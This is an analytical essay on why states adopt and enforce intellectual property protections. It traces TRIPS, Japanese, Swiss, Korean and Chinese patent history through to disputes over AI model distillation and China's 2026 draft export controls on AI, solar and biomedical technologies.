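The American campaign for worldwide rules began in 1978 with a much narrower proposal, a code to help trademark owners stop counterfeit goods at the border. The United States proposed it near the end of a round of GATT talks, but only the European Communities supported it, and the round ended in 1979 without a code. Canada and Japan backed a revised version in 1982. Several developing countries replied that GATT was the wrong place for it. In 1985 a group of experts agreed that counterfeiting was a growing problem but couldn't agree whether GATT should deal with it.

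By then American companies wanted much more than border controls. In *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015), a collection of negotiators' recollections, the former GATT official Adrian Otten explains why. Many Americans thought GATT worked well for standard manufactured goods, where the United States was losing its competitive edge, but badly for agriculture, services and intellectual property, where it was still strong. The dollar had also nearly doubled in value between 1978 and 1985, which made American exports more expensive.

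This explanation differs from the simple catching-up story because the United States had led in film and many other creative industries for decades without campaigning for a world agreement. It began campaigning when it was losing ground in other industries and its trade depended more on its strongest ones. A state may therefore champion a protective norm because it fears decline, as well as because it has recently taken the lead.

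Few people in Washington argued against the campaign. Raustiala points out that stronger protection abroad seemed likely to bring profits and jobs at home, while any losses would fall on foreigners, who couldn't vote in American elections.

WIPO already ran the Paris and Berne conventions, which made it the obvious place to negotiate, but each country had one vote there, so developing countries could outvote the rich ones. *The TRIPS Negotiations* (legalanthology.ch) attributes the move to GATT to repeated failed attempts to revise the two conventions at WIPO. In the trade system, unlike at WIPO, the United States could offer access to markets in exchange for stronger laws, and there was a procedure for punishing members that broke the rules.

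American companies formed the Intellectual Property Committee in 1986 to press for such an agreement. That September, ministers meeting in Punta del Este, Uruguay, opened a new round of GATT talks and put "trade-related aspects" of intellectual property on the agenda. The phrase clearly covered counterfeits, but governments spent more than two years arguing over whether it also covered what a patent or copyright law should contain.

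At first even America's allies were unsure. European governments had to decide who would negotiate, because the European Communities handled trade while member states handled intellectual property. Meanwhile, the American committee worked with Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, and UNICE, its European counterpart. In June 1988 the three published a joint outline of the rules they wanted. Around the same time, the European Communities accepted that the talks should cover the content of national laws, and in October the United States submitted a detailed proposal. Catherine Field, who negotiated for the United States, recalls that the outline was useful because it showed what companies on three continents could support.

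### What developing countries got in return

Many developing countries opposed a broad agreement on intellectual property until the end of 1988. They thought each country should strike its own balance between inventors and the public, and they saw little connection between intellectual property and trade. In April 1989 they agreed to negotiate on the content and enforcement of intellectual property laws, but left open whether they would accept the final package.

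Developing countries stood to gain from other parts of the package. The talks also covered textiles, farm products, tropical goods and tariffs, which mattered much more to many of them than patents did. Under the final agreements, rich countries had to phase out their import quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years. Developing countries also got until 2000 to apply most of TRIPS, and until 2005 to grant product patents in fields, such as medicine, where they hadn't granted them before.

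Refusing to negotiate on intellectual property would also have carried risks. Otten writes that governments that kept it out of the trade talks would still have had to deal with the issue, but one-on-one with the United States, which had just created Special 301. The whole trade round might also have collapsed. Field writes that some governments wanted a strong dispute settlement system because they hoped it would protect them from unilateral American action.

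Linkage also helped the American government at home. Field recalls that officials expected gains on intellectual property to build support for the whole round, including concessions to open the American textile market, which domestic producers disliked.

The countries didn't always split by wealth. The United States and India agreed on some copyright questions, while Canada joined India in opposing some American proposals on patents. The draft that the chair circulated at the end of 1991 became TRIPS with only two changes, both of which the United States had proposed. Watal and Taubman present the result as a balanced bargain, but the WTO published their book and its contributors are mostly describing their own work, so they may understate how much pressure some governments felt. Still, the concessions on textiles and the extra time were real, and help explain why countries with few patents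 of their own signed.

### Exceptions for the champion

The United States didn't accept every rule it promoted. American negotiators made sure that TRIPS left out moral rights. As a Berne member, the United States must still give authors those rights, but other countries can't bring a WTO case against it for failing to do so. In 1990 Congress passed a law that gives some moral rights to visual artists, which Raustiala calls a rare exception in American law.

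In January 1989 a GATT panel ruled against a special procedure that American producers could use to keep out imports that infringed their patents. It found that the procedure treated foreign goods less favourably than ordinary American courts treated domestic ones, and that the United States couldn't justify most of the differences. The United States was then pressing other countries to enforce patents more strictly, while its own enforcement broke a GATT rule.

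The best-known exception concerns music in bars and shops. In 1998 Congress expanded an exemption that let businesses play radio and television music without paying songwriters or music publishers. The expanded exemption covered restaurants and bars smaller than 3,750 square feet, shops smaller than 2,000, and larger businesses of either kind if they limited their equipment. The European Communities challenged it under TRIPS, which incorporates Berne's rules on public performance.

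A WTO panel ruled in June 2000 that this exemption broke the agreement, but it accepted a narrower one for small sets of the kind used at home. USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act* describes what followed. The United States said it would comply, and an arbitrator gave it until July 2001. WTO members then extended the deadline to the end of that year at the latest. In November arbitrators put the European loss at $1.1 million a year, and the United States then missed the extended deadline. In 2003 the two sides agreed on a temporary three-year settlement, under which the United States paid $3.3 million into a fund for music copyright holders. The settlement ended in December 2004, but Congress didn't change the law.

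The dispute is still open. The United States regularly files progress reports, and in 2015 it was promising to work with Congress on a solution, according to IP-Watch's *US Again Target Of Complaints Of Persistent Non-Compliance At WTO DSB* (2015). *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), records much the same exchange eleven years later. The EU delegate thanked the United States for its latest report and said the EU would like to resolve the case "as soon as possible".

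Washington was still pressing other countries on copyright in 2026. The Recording Industry Association of America's statement *USTR Special 301 Report Upholds Intellectual Property as US Trade Priority* (2026) calls copyright enforcement a top priority of American trade policy.

The sum at stake in the music case is tiny compared with American exports of films, music and software, so the case doesn't show that the United States fails to enforce copyright. The small sum also helps explain why the case has lasted so long. Many restaurant and shop owners benefit from the exemption and can complain if Congress tries to remove it. The European Union could seek permission to retaliate, but only in proportion to its loss of $1.1 million a year, which is unlikely to change many votes in Congress.

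## Can a state be bound before it leads? Japan, Switzerland and South Korea

The United States joined the Berne Convention about half a century after it had become the largest producer of copyrighted works. Japan joined in 1899, when its firms were far behind Western ones in almost every modern technology, because Britain had made membership one of its conditions for closing the British courts in Japan.

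Switzerland and South Korea also tightened their rules in return for something else, and all three countries later came to defend intellectual property. Their histories can therefore help show whether the causes of joining a norm differ from the causes of enforcing and championing it.

### Japan trades patents for its own courts

From the 1850s, Western powers imposed treaties on Japan by threatening it with their warships. Under these treaties, a British merchant in Yokohama who broke the law was tried in a British court, an arrangement known as consular jurisdiction. Ending it became one of the main aims of Japanese foreign policy.

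Japan passed a lasting patent law in 1885, but foreigners couldn't get patents under it, much as American copyright law shut out foreign authors until 1891. Western governments urged Japan to join the Paris Convention on patents and trademarks during the 1880s. Japan replied that the convention conflicted with its own patent law, according to Tsuruoka's *Industrial Property Rights Policy in Modern Japan* (2012), which uses British diplomatic letters.

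This refusal gave Japan something to bargain with. At the end of 1887 a Japanese copyist forged a British trademark. Foreign Minister Shigenobu Okuma said he had no legal power to stop it, and a British diplomat concluded that Japan would ignore such cases until the powers gave up their settlements in Japanese ports. In 1890 the British minister in Tokyo, Hugh Fraser, proposed large concessions, such as dropping a demand for foreign judges in Japan, if Japan joined both the Paris and Berne conventions.

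Okuma's successors disagreed about the offer to join. Takeaki Enomoto argued in 1891 that joining was perhaps the only concession Japan had to make, and small compared with what it would gain. Others kept removing the offer from Japanese drafts. Talks with Britain began in London at the end of 1893. When a committee started meeting there in April 1894, Japan first rejected both conventions and later held out only against Berne. Foreign Minister Munemitsu Mutsu then gave way, partly because Japan was close to war with China over Korea and he wanted the treaty signed quickly. He argued that only parliament could pass laws, and Britain agreed to delete a promise "to pass laws giving full effect to these Conventions".

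The *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, committed Japan to join the conventions before British consular jurisdiction ended. The treaty, which ended that jurisdiction, could take effect on 16 July 1899 at the earliest. Japan's membership of both conventions began the day before, on 15 July, according to WIPO.

In the inequality H + T > F, T stood for a trade benefit. Japan's benefit was instead the right to try foreigners in its own courts, which mattered far more than anything its few inventors could gain from foreign patents. Manta and Ottervik cite figures showing that Japan had only 0.6 percent as many patents per person as the United States in the 1880s, and still only 15 percent some forty years later.

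Japan ended up making part of its concession early. Its 1896 treaty with Germany protected German patents and trademarks as soon as the two governments exchanged ratifications. Other powers had treaties entitling them to any favour Japan gave one of them, so they claimed the same protection. Foreigners could apply for Japanese patents from November 1896, more than two years before the consular courts closed. During that period, a German company could use Japanese law against a copyist in Osaka, but Japan couldn't apply the same law to a German copyist. Okuma, by then back in office, accepted this because he expected few Germans to copy Japanese trademarks.

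Japan was unenthusiastic about the rules, even after joining. In 1896 a government committee looked for an interpretation that would narrow foreigners' rights. Tsuruoka (2013), in *Industrial Property Rights Policy in Modern Japan*, which covers 1894 to 1911, finds that victories over China and Russia made Japan more assertive. In 1905 it rejected a British proposal to harmonise national rules on unused patents and trademark registration, and it generally met foreign requests only as far as it had to. Military success raised Japan's standing long before its companies had much to protect, and in the interval it negotiated harder.

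### A follower's patent system

Japan complied with the conventions but used the exceptions they allowed. Under Berne's rules from 1896, an author lost the exclusive right to translation into a given language if no authorised translation appeared in that language within ten years of publication. In 1908 the convention's members replaced this rule with translation rights that lasted as long as the copyright, but they allowed existing members to keep the old rule. Japan kept it when it ratified the new text in 1910. A Tokyo publisher could then translate a ten-year-old English novel without paying, provided no authorised Japanese translation had appeared in those ten years.

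Japan kept this exception until the end of 1980, although by then it applied only to books published before a new copyright law took effect in 1971. WIPO's *Introduction of the term of protection of fifty years* (1974) explains that Japan wanted the old rule to continue for these older works. The new law also extended copyright from 30 to 50 years after the author's death, according to *Copyright System in Japan*, a history by CRIC, a Japanese copyright information centre.

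Japan's patent system had similar features. Until 1976 an inventor could patent a way of making a drug or chemical but not the substance itself, so a Japanese company that found another way to make a foreign medicine could sell it without permission. The National Academies' *The Changing Economics of Medical Technology* (1991) includes a complaint from Pfizer's side about "copycat" versions of brand-name medicines.

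Japanese patents were also narrow. Before 1988 each could contain only one independent claim, the sentence that defines what the patent covers. An inventor who found that two chemicals stopped plastic from decaying had to choose whether to claim the additive, the treated plastic or the method of treatment. Competitors could patent variations that the claim didn't cover. Fusion Systems, a small American company that had invented a microwave lamp, had filed 20 Japanese patent applications by 1983, and Mitsubishi Electric then filed 139 on closely related technology.

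The best-known complaint concerned Texas Instruments, which waited about thirty years for a Japanese patent on the integrated circuit and got it in 1989. Manta and Ottervik think the delay gave Japan time to build its own semiconductor industry. But it also let the company collect royalties from an industry many times larger than the one in 1960. Fujitsu refused to pay, and Japan's Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 2000.

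Flath (1998), in *Japanese Technology Policy*, argues that Japan designed its patent system to spread existing discoveries quickly because it had industrialised late. The system made inventors disclose early and encouraged them to license on terms that suited users. A company that needed a competitor's patent to use its own improvement could ask the government to order a licence. Nagaoka, in *Reform of Patent System in Japan and Challenges*, counts at least 23 such requests. The government never ordered a licence, but patent owners had a reason to settle for less because it might.

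Before the Second World War, General Electric and other American companies registered thousands of patents in Japan, which they would hardly have done if the patents had been worthless. Japan seems to have enforced the rights it granted reasonably well while keeping them narrow, so it would be wrong to conclude that it ignored foreign patents for most of the century.

### Japan changes sides

Japan began to close these gaps while it was still behind in some of the industries affected. In 1975, when Japan imported more medicines than it exported and American and Swiss companies led the world, its parliament passed the law allowing patents on drugs and chemicals. La Croix and Kawaura (1992) found that the share prices of Japanese drug companies rose significantly on the Tokyo stock market in response. Investors apparently expected these companies to gain more from patenting their own drugs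 than they would lose by no longer copying others' drugs. This fits the weaker form of the catching-up view, in which a country needs something to protect but doesn't have to lead. The study measures only what shareholders gained, though, and patients may have lost from higher prices.

The next changes came more from foreign pressure. By the late 1980s Japanese electronics companies were at the technological frontier, but most of the demand for broader patents came from the United States and other trading partners. Large domestic users of the patent system, such as Sony and NEC, weren't the main force behind the 1988 reform. Nagaoka also says the push for the early 1990s reforms came from abroad. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop letting competitors oppose a patent before it was granted, and to restrict compulsory licences between owners of overlapping patents.

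Japan then went further on its own initiative, starting with what a copyist had to pay after losing in court. Judges had often set damages at a standard royalty, such as the rate for government-owned patents. Suppose a copyist sells 10,000 machines at $1,000 each and makes $1 million in profit. At a standard royalty of 3 percent, it would owe $300,000 and keep $700,000, so copying would be profitable even if it always got caught. A 1998 law let the patent owner claim the profit it would have made per machine, multiplied by the number of machines the copyist sold. If the owner would have made $200 on each, it could claim $2 million, which is more than the copyist's entire profit.

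The Supreme Court also confirmed in 1998 that a patent could cover a slightly altered copy. Over the next five years, patent owners relied on the ruling in 140 lawsuits, but the courts accepted the argument in only 15.

In late 2002 Japan passed a Basic Law on Intellectual Property, which took effect in 2003, and the prime minister took charge of a headquarters for intellectual property policy. A specialised appeal court followed in 2005. Nagaoka explains that many Japanese officials and industrialists thought stronger patents had helped the American economy recover after 1980. Japan had been stagnating for a decade, and its manufacturers faced growing competition from South Korea, Taiwan and China. Like the United States in the 1980s, Japan strengthened protection when it was worried about losing ground.

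Japanese business had started to press other countries somewhat earlier. Its main federation, Keidanren, helped write the 1988 outline for TRIPS, when Japanese companies were already among the largest holders of American patents. The government took a more prominent role in 2005, when Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi proposed an international treaty against counterfeiting and piracy. Eight countries, including the United States and South Korea, signed the resulting Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in Tokyo in 2011. The European Parliament rejected it the following year over fears for internet freedom and access to medicines. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan ratified it.

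### Swiss dyes and German tariffs

Switzerland was an original member of the Paris Convention in 1883, although it had no national patent law. The convention's national treatment rule allowed this, because Switzerland gave patents to neither foreigners nor its own citizens. Switzerland and the Netherlands are the two main cases in the economist Eric Schiff's *Industrialization Without National Patents* (1971).

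Swiss voters refused to let the federal government pass a patent law in 1866 and again in 1882. Watchmakers wanted one because foreigners copied their designs, while chemical and textile firms opposed it. Voters agreed in 1887, but the 1888 law covered only inventions that an applicant could represent with a model. This protected watch mechanisms but not processes for making dye, so chemical companies in Basel could continue to copy German dyes at home and export them.

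In a 1904 trade agreement, Germany, which dominated the dye industry, reserved the right to raise tariffs on Swiss dyes if Switzerland didn't protect chemical inventions by the end of 1907. The Swiss law that took effect that December protected processes but not the chemicals themselves, and it exempted some methods of finishing textiles, so the Swiss conceded little more than Germany had demanded. Switzerland didn't allow patents on chemical products until 1978, when Basel's drug companies were among the strongest in the world.

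The German deadline explains the timing of the 1907 law well. But by then the Basel companies were developing dyes as well as copying them, and had patented their own in Germany. A Swiss patent law would therefore also have had some value for them, and they might have accepted one before long without a threat.

Schiff concluded that Switzerland had industrialised successfully without patents and that Swiss inventors had remained productive. But those inventors could still obtain patents in Germany, Britain and the United States, so this doesn't prove that patents were useless to them. A small exporting country can earn most of the income from an invention abroad, so in the terms used earlier, it can have a large H without protecting anyone at home.

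### South Korea's 1986 settlement

South Korea had joined the Paris Convention in 1980 but didn't grant patents on drugs or chemical products, and it gave foreign books little protection. In November 1985 the United States opened a Section 301 case, which could have led to tariffs on Korean goods. At the time, the United States bought about 40 percent of South Korea's exports.

The two governments settled in July 1986. South Korea agreed to pass a full copyright law, allow patents on drugs and chemicals, lengthen patent terms from 12 to 15 years and join the Universal Copyright Convention. The main laws took effect a year later. South Korea also gave some American companies special protection for products they had already patented elsewhere. The European Communities wanted the same protection for their own companies and suspended South Korea's tariff preferences from 1988 when they didn't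 get it.

Korean companies were then learning how expensive it was to have few patents. In 1986 Texas Instruments sued Samsung and eight Japanese companies over memory chips, and Samsung ended up paying royalties. A company with its own patents can offer to exchange licences or threaten to sue in return. Samsung built up a very large collection, and by 2022 it was receiving more American patents each year than any other company. Korean companies also began to use intellectual property law against one another. In 2021 SK agreed to pay its competitor LG about $1.8 billion to settle a US dispute over battery trade secrets.

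Enforcement in South Korea improved slowly. The United States kept the country on its lists of problem countries for most of the next two decades and removed it only in 2009. In 2019 South Korea introduced damages of up to three times the owner's loss for deliberate patent infringement. By then its own companies owned many of the patents that the higher damages would protect.

### Did innovation cause the enforcement?

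These cases are strong evidence that a state can adopt a protective norm before it leads. Japan and South Korea accepted rules that their own inventors barely needed, and Japan's diplomatic record shows ministers weighing the rules against what they would get in return. One such case would refute the claim that a state has to lead first. Switzerland is weaker evidence, since it gave up almost nothing by joining the Paris Convention and had some inventions to protect by 1907.

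It is harder to show that domestic innovation caused the later enforcement. American pressure on Japan and South Korea continued after they had joined, and probably increased as they became more inventive, because companies complain most about copyists who take their customers. Pressure and innovation therefore both predict stricter enforcement at about the same time. The best evidence for innovation is that Japan went beyond its promises to Washington after 1994. Chile also fits, since it never became a leader in drug research and was still on the American Priority Watch List decades after it changed its law. But that list records American companies' complaints, which are an imperfect measure of how well a country enforces its laws.

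Japan, Switzerland and South Korea championed patents only after their companies had a great deal to protect. This fits the catching-up view but is a weak test of it, because a country with few inventions has little reason to campaign for patents abroad. All three also grew rich, while many other countries accepted TRIPS and did not grow rich. A proper test would compare how the two groups enforced it.

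Each of the three also depended heavily on the state pressing it. Japan could remove British courts only with Britain's consent or by breaking a treaty with the world's strongest naval power. Swiss dye-makers needed German customers, and South Korea could hardly replace the American market. A larger country with more customers might hold out for a better offer, or sign and then enforce only the terms that suited it.

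## Has China tightened intellectual property rules because it now innovates?

Unlike South Korea in 1986, China had a home market so large that foreign companies were reluctant to risk losing it. Even so, it began writing modern intellectual property laws when its own firms had very little to protect. It passed a trademark law in 1982, a patent law in 1984 and a copyright law in 1990. Its later reforms are harder to explain, because Chinese innovation and American pressure were growing at the same time.

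### From the first patent law to the WTO

Deng Xiaoping's government wanted foreign machinery and investment, and foreign companies were more willing to bring their technology to a country that had a patent law. In a 1979 trade agreement, China had also promised the United States that it would protect patents, trademarks and copyrights. There was little demand for such protection within China. Huang and Smith point out that before Deng the state had heavily suppressed even the idea of individual achievement, let alone legal protection for inventions. Like Japan until 1976, China at first refused patents on medicines and chemicals.

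American threats explain most of China's tightening in the 1990s. Raustiala cites a description of Section 301, the trade law Washington used against China, as the "H-bomb of Trade Policy." In 1991 Washington named China a priority foreign country and prepared tariffs on $1.5 billion of its goods. In a January 1992 settlement, China agreed to grant patents on drugs and chemicals and to join the Berne Convention. Chinese drug companies invented very little at the time, so domestic innovation can't have been the reason for the drug patents.

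Washington made two more threats, in 1995 and 1996, mainly over factories pressing pirated CDs. Each led to an agreement, and in 1996 China closed about fifteen factories. But copying remained common throughout the decade. The threats produced new laws and some raids, but did much less to increase everyday enforcement.

China revised its patent law again as part of its entry into the WTO in December 2001. In the inequality H + T > F, the trade benefits of membership (T) were far larger than the gains Chinese inventors could expect from stronger patents (H).

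### Reforms that China chose for itself

The National Intellectual Property Strategy of June 2008 is the first step that China seems to have taken mainly for domestic reasons. In it, the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country strong in creating, using and protecting intellectual property by 2020. In 2007 the United States had brought a WTO case over Chinese enforcement, but it concerned a few specific rules and couldn't have required a national strategy.

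The strategy doesn't quite fit the catching-up view either, because the state acted before most firms had asked it to, based on the intellectual property it expected China to own later. Chinese planners wanted patents partly because they hoped patents would produce inventors, and local governments paid firms to file applications, which encouraged many weak ones.

Some firms were already using the courts, though. According to Huang and Smith, China had more intellectual property lawsuits than any other country as early as 2005. In 2007 the Chinese company Chint won about 330 million yuan from a joint venture of the French company Schneider Electric over a circuit breaker patent. The two sides later settled for roughly half that.

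In 2014 China opened specialised intellectual property courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The Communist Party had called for such courts the year before, in a general programme of economic reform. Huang and Smith report that foreign plaintiffs have done better than Chinese plaintiffs in patent cases there. This is evidence against critics' expectation that Chinese courts would enforce only Chinese firms' patents, but it may partly reflect which cases foreigners bring. A foreign company that expects trouble in court will probably sue only when its case is very strong.

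Huang and Smith also cite a survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, in which 96 percent of companies said in 2018 that enforcement had improved or stayed the same over five years, up from 86 percent in 2014. The 96 percent would include companies that thought enforcement had been bad and stayed bad, so it doesn't show how many saw an improvement.

### Punitive damages and the trade war

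Chinese courts used to award such low damages that copying was often profitable even when the infringer lost in court. A 2013 amendment, in force from 2014, let judges triple the damages for serious, bad-faith trademark infringement. In 2019 the legislature raised the limit to five times the base damages, and from June 2021 the same limit applied to patents and copyright.

By then the United States had imposed its 2018 tariffs, and in the "Phase One" trade agreement of January 2020 China had promised penalties heavy enough to deter infringement. American pressure may have made the final patent rule stricter or brought it forward, but the idea of punitive damages didn't come from that pressure. Chinese officials had included them in a draft patent law in 2015, before Donald Trump was president.

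Chinese courts still rarely award punitive damages. They reported doing so in 319 cases in 2023 and 460 in 2024, when they were handling more than half a million intellectual property cases a year. Some of the largest awards were between Chinese companies. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered the electric-car maker WM Motor to pay its competitor Geely about 640 million yuan for taking trade secrets. No foreign company gained from that judgment, so it is good evidence of demand within China for intellectual property protection.

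By comparison, only foreigners wanted China to change certain rules on technology imports. These rules made a foreign company that licensed its technology to a Chinese one responsible if a third party sued over it, and let the Chinese company own any improvements it made itself. The United States challenged the rules at the WTO in March 2018, and China repealed them a year later. It probably would not have done so then without the trade war.

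Each explanation accounts for different rules. Foreign pressure got China to remove terms that favoured its own buyers of technology. Domestic demand did more to strengthen courts and damages, which Chinese patent owners also use. Huang and Smith similarly write that outside pressure should matter but "China's internal incentives will carry more weight".

### Taking the fight abroad

Chinese companies now own many patents that foreigners need, especially in mobile phones, and Chinese courts have become more assertive on their behalf. In 2020 courts ordered foreign owners of phone patents not to pursue related cases in other countries, and threatened fines of up to a million yuan a day. The orders immediately helped Huawei and Xiaomi, which wanted to pay less for other companies' patents. The European Union complained to the WTO, and in July 2025 arbitrators found that the policy broke TRIPS.

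New State Council regulations on foreign-related intellectual property disputes took effect in May 2025. They offer Chinese companies advice and support in lawsuits abroad. They also restrict sending evidence out of China for foreign proceedings, and let the government retaliate against countries that use intellectual property as a pretext to hold China back.

An innovating state can evidently want strong patents at home and still try to pay less for foreign ones. Huawei collects royalties on its own patents and has fought to reduce what it owes to others. Its interests depend on whether it is granting a licence or paying for one, and Chinese policy has begun to show the same pattern.

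### Patents, royalties and the threshold

China's patent office received about 1.8 million applications in 2024, by WIPO's count, roughly three times as many as the American office and close to half the world total. International applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty are a better guide to how much companies value their inventions, because filing abroad costs more. Chinese applicants filed about 70,000 of these in 2024 and Americans about 54,000. But fewer than one in ten of all Chinese patent applications go to a foreign office, compared with nearly half of American ones.

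Measured by royalties, however, China is still a large net importer of intellectual property, decades after it began tightening its rules. In World Bank data for 2023, it paid foreigners a little over $40 billion to use their intellectual property and received roughly $11 billion for the use of its own.

This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the threshold argument, that a country tightens its rules when it starts selling more ideas than it buys. Huang and Smith come close to this version. China tightened its rules well before it reached that point, if it has reached it at all. Japan did too, raising damages for patent infringement five years before its royalty balance first turned positive in 2003.

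China's royalty deficit doesn't disprove H > F, because it measures neither H nor F. F is only the extra amount China pays because it protects foreign ideas. It excludes, for example, what a Chinese phone maker has to pay for the patents in phones it sells in Germany, since it would owe that whatever Chinese law requires. H includes inventions that Chinese firms make and use at home, which may never earn a royalty from abroad.

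Suppose China pays $42 billion and receives $11 billion, a deficit of $31 billion. If it would have paid $26 billion even with weak protection, F is $16 billion. If strong protection also leads to new inventions worth $15 billion at home and adds $5 billion to income from abroad, H is $20 billion. China then gains $4 billion a year from strong protection despite its deficit. The split is invented, and nobody knows the real one. This is a weakness of the argument, because the inequality is consistent with almost any royalty figure and so is hard to test with royalty data.

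The data are also rather crude. Much of the money passes between parts of the same multinational company, which may set the price to reduce its taxes.

### What Washington still complains about

The United States keeps China on its Priority Watch List over trade secret theft, counterfeit goods, bad-faith trademark registrations, and pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. The complaint about counterfeiting is the hardest to dismiss because of its scale. Raustiala cites a USTR report that attributed about 63 percent of the world's counterfeit goods in 2016 to manufacturers in China and Hong Kong. In October 2025, USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into whether China had kept its Phase One promises.

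The Chinese Ministry of Commerce has responded to earlier reports by saying that they lack objective standards. The government also noted in a 2018 white paper that China's royalty payments to foreign owners had reached $28.6 billion in 2017, after growing by an average of 17 percent a year since 2001. Beijing presents the royalty deficit as proof of good behaviour, although the same deficit counts against the simple threshold argument.

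Huang and Smith think the complaint about forced technology transfer is exaggerated. Only 5 percent of companies in one US-China Business Council survey said anyone had asked them to transfer technology. But the survey covered companies already doing business in China, so it left out any that stayed away because they feared such a request.

### The quarrel over distillation

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap R1 model had just drawn wide attention, had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and of using the answers to improve their own models.

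DeepSeek gave its main public answer in a *Nature* article in September 2025. Its researchers wrote that the web pages in their training data contained text from OpenAI's models, so their base model might have learned from it indirectly, but that this wasn't deliberate. This is plausible, since such text is common online, but it can't explain the accounts in Anthropic's later charge, which someone set up to collect model output.

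Distilling another company's model is much less clearly illegal than pirating a CD. TRIPS has no rule on distillation, and copyright may not cover a model's answers, because American law requires a human author. Developers rely mainly on their terms of service, which forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models, but these terms are hard to enforce against a foreign company that uses false names on its accounts. American developers are also in a weak position to object on principle, since authors and newspapers have sued them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

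A norm against distillation is therefore still forming. As one would expect, the companies with the best models want it, while DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distill it. A trailing developer gives up little by allowing distillation and may gain users.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed restricting exports of 40 more technologies. Their joint notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add them to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Exports of 14 would be banned, and the other 26 would require licences.

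The list is a draft that was open for public comment until 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. But one part took effect on 16 October and requires companies to register with MOFCOM before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, including in deals already under way on that date. Companies must also register if a foreign party is about to take over the technology's owner.

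That last requirement fits an earlier concern about Western buyers acquiring China's advanced technology and best start-ups. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes consultations in which MOFCOM asked leading AI and chip companies how to prevent this. Officials also discussed limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights (the trained parameters).

The draft was milder than that. Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson's answers to reporters, explains how the draft rules would treat AI companies. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests) would not. A company that released a restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence almost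 as soon as it applied. The rules wouldn't cover anything already public.

DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the leading general-purpose models as the target. For agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the intended use also matters. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists proposed export bans on high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and on models trained on China's core data. Some thresholds outside AI are numerical. For example, polysilicon technology for solar panels would need an export licence if one production line can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year.

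### Guarding a lead or limiting danger?

The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. The clearest example is its proposed ban on exporting technology that lets AI write and alter malicious software by itself. The ministry's spokesperson warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, and said that AI must stay under human control. A licence requirement for AI that helps find security flaws has a similar purpose. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links these worries to Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

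Other items have little to do with danger to the public. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, mentions design methods for stacked AI chips. The bans on agents for defence and models trained on sensitive data protect state secrets. The solar items are mostly manufacturing methods, though the ministry cites their use in spacecraft and drones.

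Two features suggest that the larger aim is to guard a lead. First, the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for a commercial secret, which loses its value when everyone has something better, but a tool for attacking power stations can still do harm after a newer one exists. Second, the automatic licence for open-source releases would let a company give a powerful restricted model to anyone, including people who would misuse it. The proposed bans, such as the one on malicious code, are probably stricter because they don't allow licences.

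None of this would limit what a Chinese developer may train or sell at home. A patent lets its owner choose whom to sell to, whereas the draft would let the state stop the owner from selling abroad. Britain once treated its textile machinery in much the same way. British machine-makers disliked the restrictions, and Chinese developers who lose foreign deals may too.

Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times give an explanation for the revision that almost exactly matches the catching-up view. They say China used to rely on importing technology and now exports it too, so it has to stop core technologies from leaking out. But the same list covers both solar power, where China dominates world production, and AI, where its best models are still behind, so China evidently didn't wait until it led in a technology to protect it.

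The United States had also just set an example in June 2026, when its Commerce Department put export controls on advanced AI models and allowed their release only to certain trusted partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step novel. The department also took the novel view that merely giving a foreigner access to a model is an export. That is much stricter than the Chinese draft, which does not restrict access. By early July, Washington had revoked its order on Anthropic's core models, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

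MOFCOM's spokesperson said the Chinese revision followed international practice and wasn't aimed at any country. There is some reason to doubt the second claim. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the same catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in the sale. The new draft could give it similar leverage. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of Chinese models, without actually doing so.

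In the draft, the ministry also promises easier exports for technology-sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. For thirty years, the United States made access to its market depend on accepting American technology rules. China now has technology to bargain with, and this offer is a small first attempt to use the same method.

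## Do Chinese AI developers adopt safety practices as they near the frontier?

Between August and December 2026, several of China's leading AI developers delayed a model's release, limited its hacking skills or paid outsiders to test it. Until then they had rarely published safety results. On the catching-up view, they changed because their models had become good enough to be dangerous, so it matters how close those models are to the frontier.

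### How far behind Chinese models are

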